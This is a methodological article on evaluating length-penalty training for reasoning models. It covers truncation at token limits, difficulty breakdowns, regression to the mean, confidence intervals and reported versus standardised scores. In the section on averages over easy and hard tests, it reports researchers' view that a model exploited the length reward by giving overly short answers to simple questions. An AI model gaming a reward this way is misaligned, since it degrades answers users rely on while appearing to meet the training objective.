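With every reward, response length fell quickly at first during training, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. It then levelled off, while accuracy continued to change.

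At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the Kimi-style reward did best because it shortened responses the most. At 32,000 tokens, the reasoning of the model trained with it collapsed, possibly because of the constant pressure to shorten responses, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. Laser's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell as responses got shorter, then recovered in the second stage. Truncation also recovered more evenly than the Kimi-style reward. On LiveCodeBench, the Kimi-style reward was again best at 2,000 tokens but about level with the others at higher limits.

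A group that tested only at 2,000 tokens would therefore have chosen the reward that most damaged mathematical reasoning. The result also depends on when in training the checkpoint was taken, since at 32,000 tokens a Laser checkpoint from the low point would suggest a serious loss, while a later one from the same run would not. The comparison uses training curves for a single small model, so it is better evidence for how the rewards rank than for the size of the differences between them.

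Wu, Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-0.6B with a length target that they adjusted during training so that 10% of correct responses always exceeded it. Compared with a fixed target, this gave better results at a limit of 4,000 tokens and equal or worse results at 32,000.

They also trained seven Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, using a truncation-based recipe. On AIME 2025, responses became about 15% to 47% shorter, and mean@8 stayed the same or rose for every model. For these models, the results table gives only one score each, not a score at every limit, and omits completion rates. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 13.3% to 24.6% while its average response length fell from 14,900 tokens to 8,900. Some of that gain could come from more responses finishing within the token limit.

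### Splitting efficiency into its parts

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose reporting completion as a separate part of a model's efficiency. They count cut-off responses as wrong, which gives

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × conditional accuracy / average tokens.

The left-hand side is accuracy per token, which puts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 38% accuracy, ahead of GPT-5 mini, with 79%. The right-hand side is more useful because it shows where a difference comes from. In the invented case at 8,000 tokens, the shortened model's accuracy is 1.15 times the long-reasoning model's, and

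1.15 = (98/60) × (60/85) = 1.63 × 0.71.

The whole gain comes from finishing more often, and the finished responses are less accurate. The 0.71 makes this drop in accuracy look larger than it is, because the long-reasoning model finished mainly the easier questions.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles in which the model has to keep track of several people's clothes, location and other details through as many as 250 statements. They also tested 14 of the models on GSM8K, ProofWriter (logical proofs) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). The limit was 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response together. Two pairs of models on CogniLoad show what accuracy alone would hide:

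| Model | Accuracy | Finished | Correct among finished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 98% | 78% | 6,232 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 51% | 88% | 58% | 12,013 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46% | 79% | 58% | 15,046 |

OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same accuracy, but o4-mini usually fails by giving a wrong answer, while Gemini usually fails by running out of tokens. A higher limit could help Gemini a lot and o4-mini hardly at all. Microsoft's two Phi models are equally accurate when they finish, so the five-point gap between them comes from how often they finish.

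Most of the less efficient models on CogniLoad finished their responses but got the answer wrong. Responses cut off at the token limit were concentrated in a few combinations of model and test. The highest cut-off rate for any model was 9.4% on ProofWriter, 11.7% on GSM8K and 27.8% on CogniLoad, but 85.9% on ZebraLogic. That last rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a widely used starting model. A penalty that merely got this model to stop in time could raise its ZebraLogic score considerably.

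A higher limit might not do the same, because many of the cut-off responses on CogniLoad seem to have been stuck in a loop. About half of the short phrases near the end of these responses were repeats.

Models that gave more correct answers per token on one test also tended to do so on the others. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.64, compared with 0.34 for accuracy. With only 14 models, both figures are very uncertain.

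The CogniLoad table appears to count cut-off responses as complete for one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL. The model has a completion rate of 100% and an accuracy of 6%, and Kaiser and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor reasoning. But its responses average exactly 2,048 tokens (2,045 for correct ones and 2,048 for wrong ones), so a separate limit of 2,048 tokens almost certainly stopped nearly all of them. In any results table, an average length that matches a common limit is a warning sign that responses were cut off.

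### When a low limit is the right one

Some services have a hard token limit, because of cost or because users won't wait. If a company has to stop every response at 8,000 tokens, the shortened model in the invented case is the better choice, with 59% correct answers against 51%. Nie and colleagues argue that accuracy at the limit in actual use is what matters, since raising the limit until every response finishes can multiply waiting times. Such a test can show that a model is more accurate at 8,000 tokens, but not that the length penalty left its reasoning intact.

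Raising the limit doesn't always increase token use much. When Verma raised it on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, average use rose by only 1%, because almost every response already finished within the lower limit.

A low-limit test should also treat unfinished responses as the service would. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) notes that stopping a model at the limit tends to underestimate its ability. A service could instead ask the model to answer from its reasoning so far.

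On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues first ran each question with thinking off, then with thinking on if the first attempt ran out of tokens. If the reasoning hit its own token limit, they gave the unfinished reasoning back to the model with thinking off and allowed extra tokens for an answer. With a reasoning limit of 2,048 tokens, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2% and used about the same number of tokens overall. With a limit of 4,096, more of the reasoning finished within the limit, and the gain was only 2.2 points.

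If a model has a non-thinking mode, the comparison should include it. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, the non-thinking mode scored 68.4% on MATH-500, slightly more than the two-step procedure, and used about a third of the tokens. A model trained with a length penalty could therefore outscore a thinking model cut off at that limit without outscoring the best alternative, the non-thinking mode.

### What a paper should print

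Many papers now use a limit of 32,768 tokens. Wu and colleagues chose it for their tests of DOT so as not to cut responses off too early, and *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch* (2025) took it from the Qwen3 team's recommended settings. It is a sensible default, but the ZebraLogic result shows that most of a model's responses can still hit it. A paper should therefore print:

- the token limit, and whether it includes the prompt;
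- the share of responses that hit the limit, for every model on every test;
- the rule for scoring those responses;
- the average response length, along with the median and a high percentile, as Verma recommends;
- accuracy at a generous limit, even if the intended use has a lower one.

If cut-off responses count as wrong, readers can work out the conditional accuracy by dividing accuracy by the completion rate.

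Verma suggests finding a generous limit by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no responses hit it and accuracy stops rising. When models are compared, the limit has to be generous enough for the one with the longest responses, usually the starting model or the control run. If some responses never finish, the share of responses cut off will level off above zero, as it did for Nohara and colleagues, and the paper should report that share.

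If a model has no information about the token limit, the limit can't affect the tokens that come before it. Evaluators can therefore generate each response once with a limit of 32,000 tokens, then measure accuracy at lower limits by scoring just the first 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The resulting curve for each model shows where a length penalty stops helping and starts to reduce accuracy, which a single score averaged over many limits would hide.

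## Results broken down by difficulty and by correctness

Suppose 90% of the questions in a test are easy for a model and 10% are hard. Before training with a length penalty, the model answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. After training, it answers 96% and 28% correctly. The total score barely moves:

before: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

after: 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 28% = 89.2%

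A paper could truthfully report that overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points even though the model answers 30% fewer of the hard questions correctly. In general, if a share h of the questions is hard and accuracy on them falls by d points, overall accuracy doesn't change if accuracy on the easy questions rises by d·h/(1 − h) points. In this example, that rise would be 1.3 points.

### Averages over easy and hard tests

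The same thing happens when a paper averages several benchmarks. If four are easy and one is hard, a two-point gain on each easy benchmark cancels an eight-point loss on the hard one.

Liu and colleagues, who developed Laser, ran a truncation experiment in which they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three target lengths. The results show that an average can hide large differences. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

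| Target length | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | −2.1 | −0.7 | +0.6 | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| 6,144 tokens | −3.0 | −5.4 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −6.2 | −9.4 | −4.8 | −9.7 | −7.5 |

With the longest target, accuracy falls by 1.6 points on average, but it falls by 4.1 points on AIME, where the model loses 14% of its correct answers. The 1.6-point average counts each test equally. If each question counted equally, the average loss would be 0.6 points, because AIME has just 30 of the roughly 1,245 questions.

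Accuracy sometimes falls more on easier tests than on harder ones. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with the 8,192-token target, its accuracy fell by 1.2 points on AIME and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. They also retrained the 1.5B model with Arora and Zanette's penalty. At α = 0.1, its largest loss was 6.9 points on MATH-500, the easiest test, while its accuracy rose by 0.1 on AIME and 1.6 on OlympiadBench. Liu and colleagues think the model was exploiting the length term by giving overly short answers to simple questions.

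Both patterns make sense, since a fixed target mostly cuts off responses to hard questions, while a penalty based on comparing responses within a group also affects responses to easy ones. A paper therefore needs to report results on easy and hard tests separately, whichever penalty it uses.

### Questions the model solves some of the time

Benchmarks differ in style and subject as well as difficulty, so it also helps to group the questions within one benchmark by difficulty. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 responses to every question in GSM8K and MATH-500 from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They called a question hard if the model solved it in at most 25% of attempts, easy if in more than 75%, and partially solvable otherwise.

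They then checked how accuracy varied with length. To put different questions on one scale, they used the z from Arora and Zanette's penalty, where z = 0 is the mean length of a question's correct responses.

On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost every length and dropped slightly for very long responses. On hard questions, it was low at every length. Length mattered mainly for the partially solvable questions, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below z = 0 and fell on both sides.

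Subtracting the easy and hard questions leaves only 36 of the 500 MATH-500 questions in that middle range for the 1.7B model, 20 for the 4B and 23 for the 8B. If a length penalty cut accuracy on these questions by 20 points, the total score would fall by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

So far, the models had received no extra training, and the differences in length arose by chance. He and colleagues next trained the models with a deliberately simple reward: 1 for a correct answer, minus the response length as a fraction of 6,144 tokens. Accuracy changed little on the hardest and easiest questions. It changed most on questions of medium difficulty, and often rose on those the starting model had solved 25% to 50% of the time.

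Part of that rise may have come from the reward for correct answers. Ordinary GRPO, with no length term, brought Qwen3-4B to 62.9% on the MATH-500 questions in this group.

Narrow bins can also contain too few questions to support a conclusion. He and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with their method, CARE, which rewards shorter or longer responses depending on which are more accurate for each question. On HMMT 2026, among questions that the starting Qwen3-4B had solved 50% to 75% of the time, GRPO scored 56.3% and CARE 81.3%. The percentages imply that this bin contains only one question, which each model attempted 32 times. He and colleagues warn that some of these bins are small, but a table of bins should also give the number of questions in each.

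### Why the hardest bin looks unharmed

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a difficulty bin can't lose more than its starting accuracy. Of the 68 MATH-500 questions that were hard for the 1.7B model, it failed 25 in all 64 attempts, so a length penalty can't measurably lower its accuracy on those 25.

If accuracy in the hardest bin falls from 4% to 1%, the model has lost three quarters of its correct answers in that bin, but the line looks flat on a plot with an axis from 0% to 100%. Reporting the number of correct responses before and after training would make the loss visible. Putting the questions that the starting model never solved in a separate bin also helps, since they can only dilute a loss on the others.

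In the easiest bin, by contrast, accuracy can only stay the same or fall, because the same model solved those 284 MATH-500 questions in all 64 attempts. Accuracy on questions in the middle can rise or fall, which may partly explain why they seem the most sensitive to length.

### MATH-500's five levels

Some papers report that accuracy holds at every level of difficulty. They often use MATH-500, whose questions are labeled from 1 to 5 by difficulty. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that accuracy stayed largely stable at all five levels, though it uses supervised training instead of a length reward. The researchers noticed that models reason more briefly when a prompt contains several questions, so they collected short correct solutions from three-question prompts and trained the model to reproduce them for single questions.

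After this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy went from 95.6% to 96.0%. On AIME 2025, it used 34% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

The five levels are too easy for this model. Before training, its accuracy was 95.6%, or 22 wrong answers. Level 5 contains 134 questions, so even if all 22 mistakes were there, the model would have solved 84% of that level. Stable accuracy across the levels shows only that the model can still solve questions that were already easy for it. The evidence for stable accuracy is stronger for the other model in the breakdown, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started at 91.6% on MATH-500, leaving more room for a loss, and lost only 0.4 points on AIME 2025.

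Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, also use the five levels, but they break down only response length. Their method estimates the length at which responses to each training question are most accurate, and penalises correct responses that exceed it. With the 1.5B model, the percentage of tokens saved fell from level 1 to level 4, then rose at level 5. They suggest that the model avoids wasting tokens on extremely difficult questions. It could also be stopping too early on questions it used to solve, and checking this would require the accuracy at level 5.

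Their results on whole benchmarks are more informative. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose for all three models they trained, from 24.2% to 25.0% for the 1.5B, from 35.0% to 40.8% for the 7B, and from 69.2% to 71.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Each model gave four responses to each of 30 questions, so the 1.5B model's gain is only one extra correct response, but the results show no sign of a loss on this hard test.

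Hu and colleagues also tested three released versions of ThinkPrune, a method that tightens a truncation penalty in stages. All three started from the same 1.5B model:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.9% | 24.2% |
| Target of 4,000 tokens | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| Then 3,000 | 84.0% | 20.0% |
| Then 2,000 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The last version lost 2% of its correct answers on MATH-500 and 31% on AIME, so testing only on MATH-500 would have shown almost no loss. AIME is a small test, which makes the 31% figure imprecise, but accuracy there fell at every stage.

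MATH-500 is also poor at separating good reasoning models from weaker ones. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran many open models under the same conditions. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 88.4% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking 94.4% on MATH-500, but on AIME 2025 they scored 23.3% and 76.7%. A moderate loss of accuracy from a length penalty could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark where these two models differ by only six points.

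### Three ways to sort questions

Researchers sort questions by human labels, by how often a model solves them, or by how many tokens it uses on them.

Human difficulty labels, such as the five levels in MATH, are the same for every model and paper, and they don't vary by chance from run to run. But they describe what people find difficult, and every level may be easy for a strong model, as the Qwen3-4B-Thinking example shows.

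Difficulty measured by solve rate depends on the model. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses to each of 7,500 MATH questions and called a question easy if all ten were correct and hard if none were. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 3,489 questions were easy and 889 were hard. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the same model after further reinforcement learning, 5,354 were easy and 722 were hard. Difficulty bins must therefore come from one fixed model, normally the starting model. Otherwise, the "hard" scores before and after training would cover different questions.

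Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the solve rate. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, it has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts, which would put the question in the hard bin with those the model can never solve.

Token use is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect because it requires no correct answers. DAST, a training method that He and colleagues compare with their own, estimates difficulty from a token budget. But response length is an unreliable measure of difficulty. In most of Su and colleagues' experiments, responses to questions the model never solved were shorter on average than responses to questions it occasionally solved. Sorting by length would therefore put some of the hardest questions in a medium bin. A length penalty is also meant to change length, so sorting by it makes the token savings in each bin harder to interpret.

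### Regression to the mean

If researchers use the same samples to sort questions by the starting model's solve rate and to compute its score, the hard bin will appear to improve even if the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean: some questions are in the hard bin because the model was unlucky with them, and on average it will do better on those questions when sampled again.

Suppose a test has 100 questions that the starting model solves 10% of the time and 100 that it solves 40% of the time. Researchers sample eight responses per question and put a question in the hard bin if at most two are correct. On average, the bin will contain 96 questions from the first group and 32 from the second. Now suppose training with a length penalty cuts every solve rate by a quarter, to 7.5% and 30%.

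| What the researchers measure | Accuracy in the hard bin |
|---|---|
| Starting model, on the samples that set the bins | 11.6% |
| Starting model, on new samples | 17.4% |
| Penalised model, on new samples | 13.1% |

The second row shows that accuracy on hard questions fell by more than four points, although it seems to have risen by more than one if the first row is compared with the third. The easy bin has the opposite bias. Accuracy there seems to fall because lucky correct answers put some of the questions in that bin.

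Researchers can fix this by using one set of samples to sort the questions and another to score the starting model. With 64 responses per question, they can sort by the first 32 and score the other 32, then swap the halves and average the results so that every response contributes to the score. Some questions will still be in the wrong bin, but these errors will no longer bias the comparison toward either model.

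Taking more samples also reduces the bias, and human labels avoid it altogether. In the example, with 64 responses per question and a cut-off of 16 correct, only about one of the 40% questions would be put in the hard bin, and the bias would shrink from nearly six points to less than 0.2.

A control run is another way to deal with this bias. If researchers bin the questions using the starting model and then sample new responses from both the control run and the penalised run, the bias affects both equally. The comparison of GRPO with CARE by He et al. has this advantage. On the MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-4B had originally solved at most 25% of the time, GRPO scored 23.0% and CARE 24.3%. On the easiest questions, GRPO scored 98.7% and CARE 98.6%.

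The comparison by He and colleagues of the simple length penalty with the starting model is less reliable. Accuracy rose slightly for the hardest questions and fell slightly for the easiest, as regression to the mean would predict, and they don't say whether they sorted the questions with separate samples. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of the larger gains on the middle questions, because it would have pushed accuracy the same way when they rewarded longer responses instead. In that experiment, accuracy rose on some of the middle questions and fell on others.

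### Correct and wrong responses

Average length needs a similar breakdown, because wrong responses are usually longer than correct ones. If a is accuracy, and L_c and L_w are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, then

average length = a·L_c + (1 − a)·L_w.

The average can fall for three different reasons, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Accuracy | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Average | Saving |
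|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 3,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 6,600 tokens | – |
| Wrong responses get shorter | 60% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 36% |
| Correct responses get shorter | 60% | 1,500 | 12,000 | 5,700 | 14% |
| More responses are correct | 70% | 3,000 | 12,000 | 5,700 | 14% |

The model with the largest saving produces correct solutions that are exactly as long as before. Its saving comes from wrong responses. Users pay for those too, so the saving is real, but it does not show that the model learned to solve problems more concisely.

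Wrong answers are commonly longer than correct ones. Prucs and colleagues gave each model one attempt per question on five tests and estimated the computation it used. They report that 97% of the models used more computation on wrong answers than on correct ones. They list 19 models, and 18 of 19 would be 95%, so they probably counted some models more than once, for example with different reasoning settings. The gap is larger in computation than in tokens because attention takes more computation per token as an answer gets longer.

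Su and colleagues measured the gap in tokens, with a limit of 8,000 per response:

| Model | Test | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

One reason is that hard questions lead to both long responses and mistakes. But Su and colleagues found a connection between length and accuracy even among responses to the same question. They ranked the ten responses to each question by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. For DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest responses were the most accurate. In the other three cases, accuracy peaked at the second or fourth shortest. Some of the longest responses were wrong because they had hit the token limit.

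Su and colleagues then trained both models to favour the shorter of two sampled responses to each question, whether or not it was correct. Average length fell by about 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. They attribute most of the saving to shorter wrong responses. Correct responses became only 10% to 25% shorter.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger on GSM8K, where wrong responses shrank by a much larger percentage than correct ones. On MATH, both shrank by similar percentages. If both became at most 25% shorter and accuracy held steady, the average length could not have fallen by 30%, so the reported ranges probably combine different models or stages of training.

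Wrong responses may not account for most of the token savings even though they are longer, because there are usually fewer of them. With the MATH lengths in the table for the DeepSeek model, shortening correct and wrong responses by the same percentage would save more tokens on the correct ones whenever accuracy was above 69%. To show where the savings come from, a paper has to report accuracy and the lengths of correct and wrong responses, all before and after training.

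Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately can also reveal problems during training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their simple length penalty, average length fell at first and then rose again. Correct responses were still getting shorter, but wrong ones remained much longer, and fewer responses contained a final answer that the grading program could read. Accuracy among responses with a readable answer stayed stable, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

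Even the average length of correct responses can be misleading, because it covers different questions before and after training. Suppose a model solves 80 easy questions with 2,000 tokens each and 20 hard ones with 10,000 tokens each, for an average of 3,600. If it then fails half of the hard ones and nothing else changes, the average for correct responses drops to 2,889. Correct responses appear 20% shorter, although the remaining solutions are as long as before. To avoid this, researchers can compare lengths only on questions that the model solves both before and after training, averaging within each question before averaging across questions.

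## Sampling noise and the claim of no loss

Suppose a model scores 50% on AIME before training with a length penalty and 46.7% afterwards. The test has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the model answered one fewer question correctly. The researchers find that the difference is not statistically significant and write that accuracy was preserved.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is preserved. It only means that the data are compatible with no change, and data from a small test are also compatible with large losses. To support a claim of equivalence such as "accuracy is preserved", researchers have to rule out any loss big enough to matter.

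They can do this by choosing a margin before they see the results, meaning the largest loss they would still accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and claim no loss only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. These invented results use a margin of two points:

| Measured change | 95% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −9.0 to +3.0 | no | undecided |
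| −0.2 | −1.5 to +1.1 | no | no loss beyond the margin |
| −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | yes | a real loss, but an acceptable one |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance. It also includes a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. Researchers who study length penalties could run a similar test by comparing two halves of the starting model's responses. If their method often finds a difference between the halves, it underestimates the noise.

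### Noise from responses and noise from questions

A score is noisy because the model's responses vary and because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If x is the model's solve rate on a question, n the number of questions and K the number of responses to each, then

variance of the score = [Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K] / n.

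Var(x) measures how much the solve rate differs from question to question. Sampling more responses per question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one response per question, two responses cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

Question noise matters because AIME is used to represent hard mathematics in general, and the organisers could have set 30 other questions. Ignoring this noise makes intervals too narrow. For example, researchers with 64 responses to each of 30 questions might treat all 1,920 responses as independent. If two models score near 50%, this gives an interval of about ±3 points for the difference, however much the effect of training varies between questions.

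### The paired interval

Since both models answer the same questions, researchers can calculate the change in solve rate on each question. If d is the average change and s the standard deviation of the changes, the 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 × s/√n.

Suppose that after training, the solve rate is the same on 20 AIME questions, 30 points lower on six and 20 points higher on four. The average change is −3.3 points and the standard deviation of the changes is 15 points, so the 95% interval is −3.3 ± 1.96 × 15/√30, or about −8.8 to +2.1 points. The loss isn't statistically significant, but it could be almost nine points.

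Without pairing, the interval would be far wider. If solve rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, comparing the two models' averages gives an interval of ±20 points. Pairing removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty, which affect both models.

The ±5.4 is correct only if the researchers know each solve rate exactly. Estimating the rates from K responses per question from each model adds twice the average of x(1 − x)/K to s². A plausible value for the average of x(1 − x) is 0.12. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports a run-to-run standard deviation of 6.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, which implies that value.

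| Responses per question | Interval for these 30 questions only | Interval for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±17.5 | ±18.3 |
| 4 | ±8.8 | ±10.3 |
| 16 | ±4.4 | ±6.9 |
| 64 | ±2.2 | ±5.8 |
| 256 | ±1.1 | ±5.5 |
| No limit | 0 | ±5.4 |

The first 16 responses help a lot. After 64, only more questions can narrow the last column noticeably. For an interval of ±2 points, the number of questions has to be

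n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216,

even with unlimited responses. That is more than seven years of AIME, and the older questions may be in the model's training data.

Even 216 questions are too few for a margin of two points. If the penalty has no effect, half the time the measured change will still be below zero and the lower end of the interval below −2 points. An 80% chance of passing requires replacing 1.96 in the formula with 2.8, which raises the number of questions to about 441. The standard deviation of 0.15 is only an example, and papers should report their own, which will be smaller if the penalty affects most questions in the same way.

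Many papers report only average scores, so readers can't calculate a paired interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one response per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is either model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy on AIME, this gives an interval of ±18 points, in line with the first row of the table. At 90% on MATH-500, it gives ±2.6 points, so a single run can't establish a two-point margin.

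Wang also found that, in paired comparisons, response noise is usually larger than question noise, so averaging over several responses is worthwhile. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, the smallest difference that would typically be significant was 11 points without pairing or averaging and 2 to 4 points with both. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

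None of these intervals include the variation between training runs. Measuring that takes several runs with different seeds, as Arora and Zanette did.

### The same model, tested again

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The same model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023. The paper describes variations of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but they are probably ranges, because no standard deviation in the main results exceeds 9 points.

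The researchers also varied the settings of the test:

- Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, moved accuracy by up to 15 points.
- Top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8 points.
- Running the same test on five computing clusters moved AIME scores by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model.
- Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model's AIME score and changed another's by 4.5 points.
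- Lower token limits and missing chat templates (the layout in which a model expects its prompts) generally reduced accuracy.

Some of this variation is again sampling noise. With a standard deviation of six points per run and ten runs per cluster, the highest and lowest averages among five identical clusters would typically differ by about four points.

The researchers recommend at least ten runs for small tests. They then retested published models in one set-up, with ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on larger tests. These are some of the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs:

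| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | 22.3 ± 4.2 | 86.6 ± 0.8 |
| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | 21.0 ± 5.0 | 84.7 ± 0.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement for them or for STILL-3. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, mainly on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR was the only one of the group with clear gains across the tests.

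The two L1 models were trained to control the length of their responses. L1-Max scores one point below the starting model on AIME 2024, but response noise alone gives that difference an interval of about ±4 points. Ten runs are therefore not enough to show that L1-Max stayed within two points of the starting model, even on these 30 questions. L1-Exact scores 4.3 points below the starting model on AIME 2024, slightly more than response noise would explain, but matches it on AIME 2025.

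The same caution applies to the models whose gains vanished, because a gain that isn't significant may still be real. The test in the paper's opening figure is also too strict, because it compares the improvements with the spread of the starting model's single runs, and an average over ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's lead of six points on AIME 2024 is larger than the response noise of about ±4.5, so it probably did better on those questions, but it's unclear whether it would on others.

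### Reported and standardised scores

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using 32 responses per question and the same grading program and family of prompts for every model. The table compares their results with the scores the models' developers reported.

| Model | Test | Reported | Standardised | Difference |
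|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 | −15.8 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 | −8.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 | −7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 45.6 | −2.5 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2025 | 67.4 | 66.0 | −1.4 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
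| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | MATH | 91.9 | 92.0 | +0.1 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.9 | +0.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 60.2 | 64.6 | +4.3 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 | +4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 | +6.4 |

Eight scores fell and six rose. If the only cause were developers picking lucky runs, nearly all the scores should have fallen. Tu and colleagues also blame differences in prompts, dataset versions, answer formats and numbers of samples, which can raise or lower a score. They treat the table as evidence that scores depend heavily on the set-up, since some differences come from comparing different metrics. But seven of the nine AIME scores fell, including all those that changed a lot, which is the pattern selective reporting on a small test would produce.

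The starting model scored 31.2% on AIME 2024 in the same set-up, slightly more than Open-RS3. Averaged over six tests, Open-RS3 scored 49.0% and the starting model 49.5%, while Open-RS3's median response was about 20% shorter. So the training may have produced a modest token saving at similar accuracy, rather than the large accuracy gain that first appeared.

STILL-3 scored only 0.3 points above the starting model in this retest, and six points above it in *A Sober Look*. The two groups used the same 30 questions.

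### Pass@k as a test for lost solutions

A length penalty could make a model unable to solve some questions that it used to solve occasionally. Pass@k is suited to finding such losses. A question with solve rate p contributes p to mean@k but 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. With k = 64, a question with a 5% solve rate already contributes 0.96 to pass@k, so its contribution can barely rise if the solve rate improves, but it falls to 0 if the model can no longer solve the question.

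This is why mean@k can rise while pass@k falls, as in the invented test with two questions. Training can easily have this effect, because if the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one to reinforce. Mean@k can also fall while pass@k barely changes. If the solve rate on every question falls from 50% to 30%, pass@64 stays at almost 100%, but the user gets far fewer correct answers.

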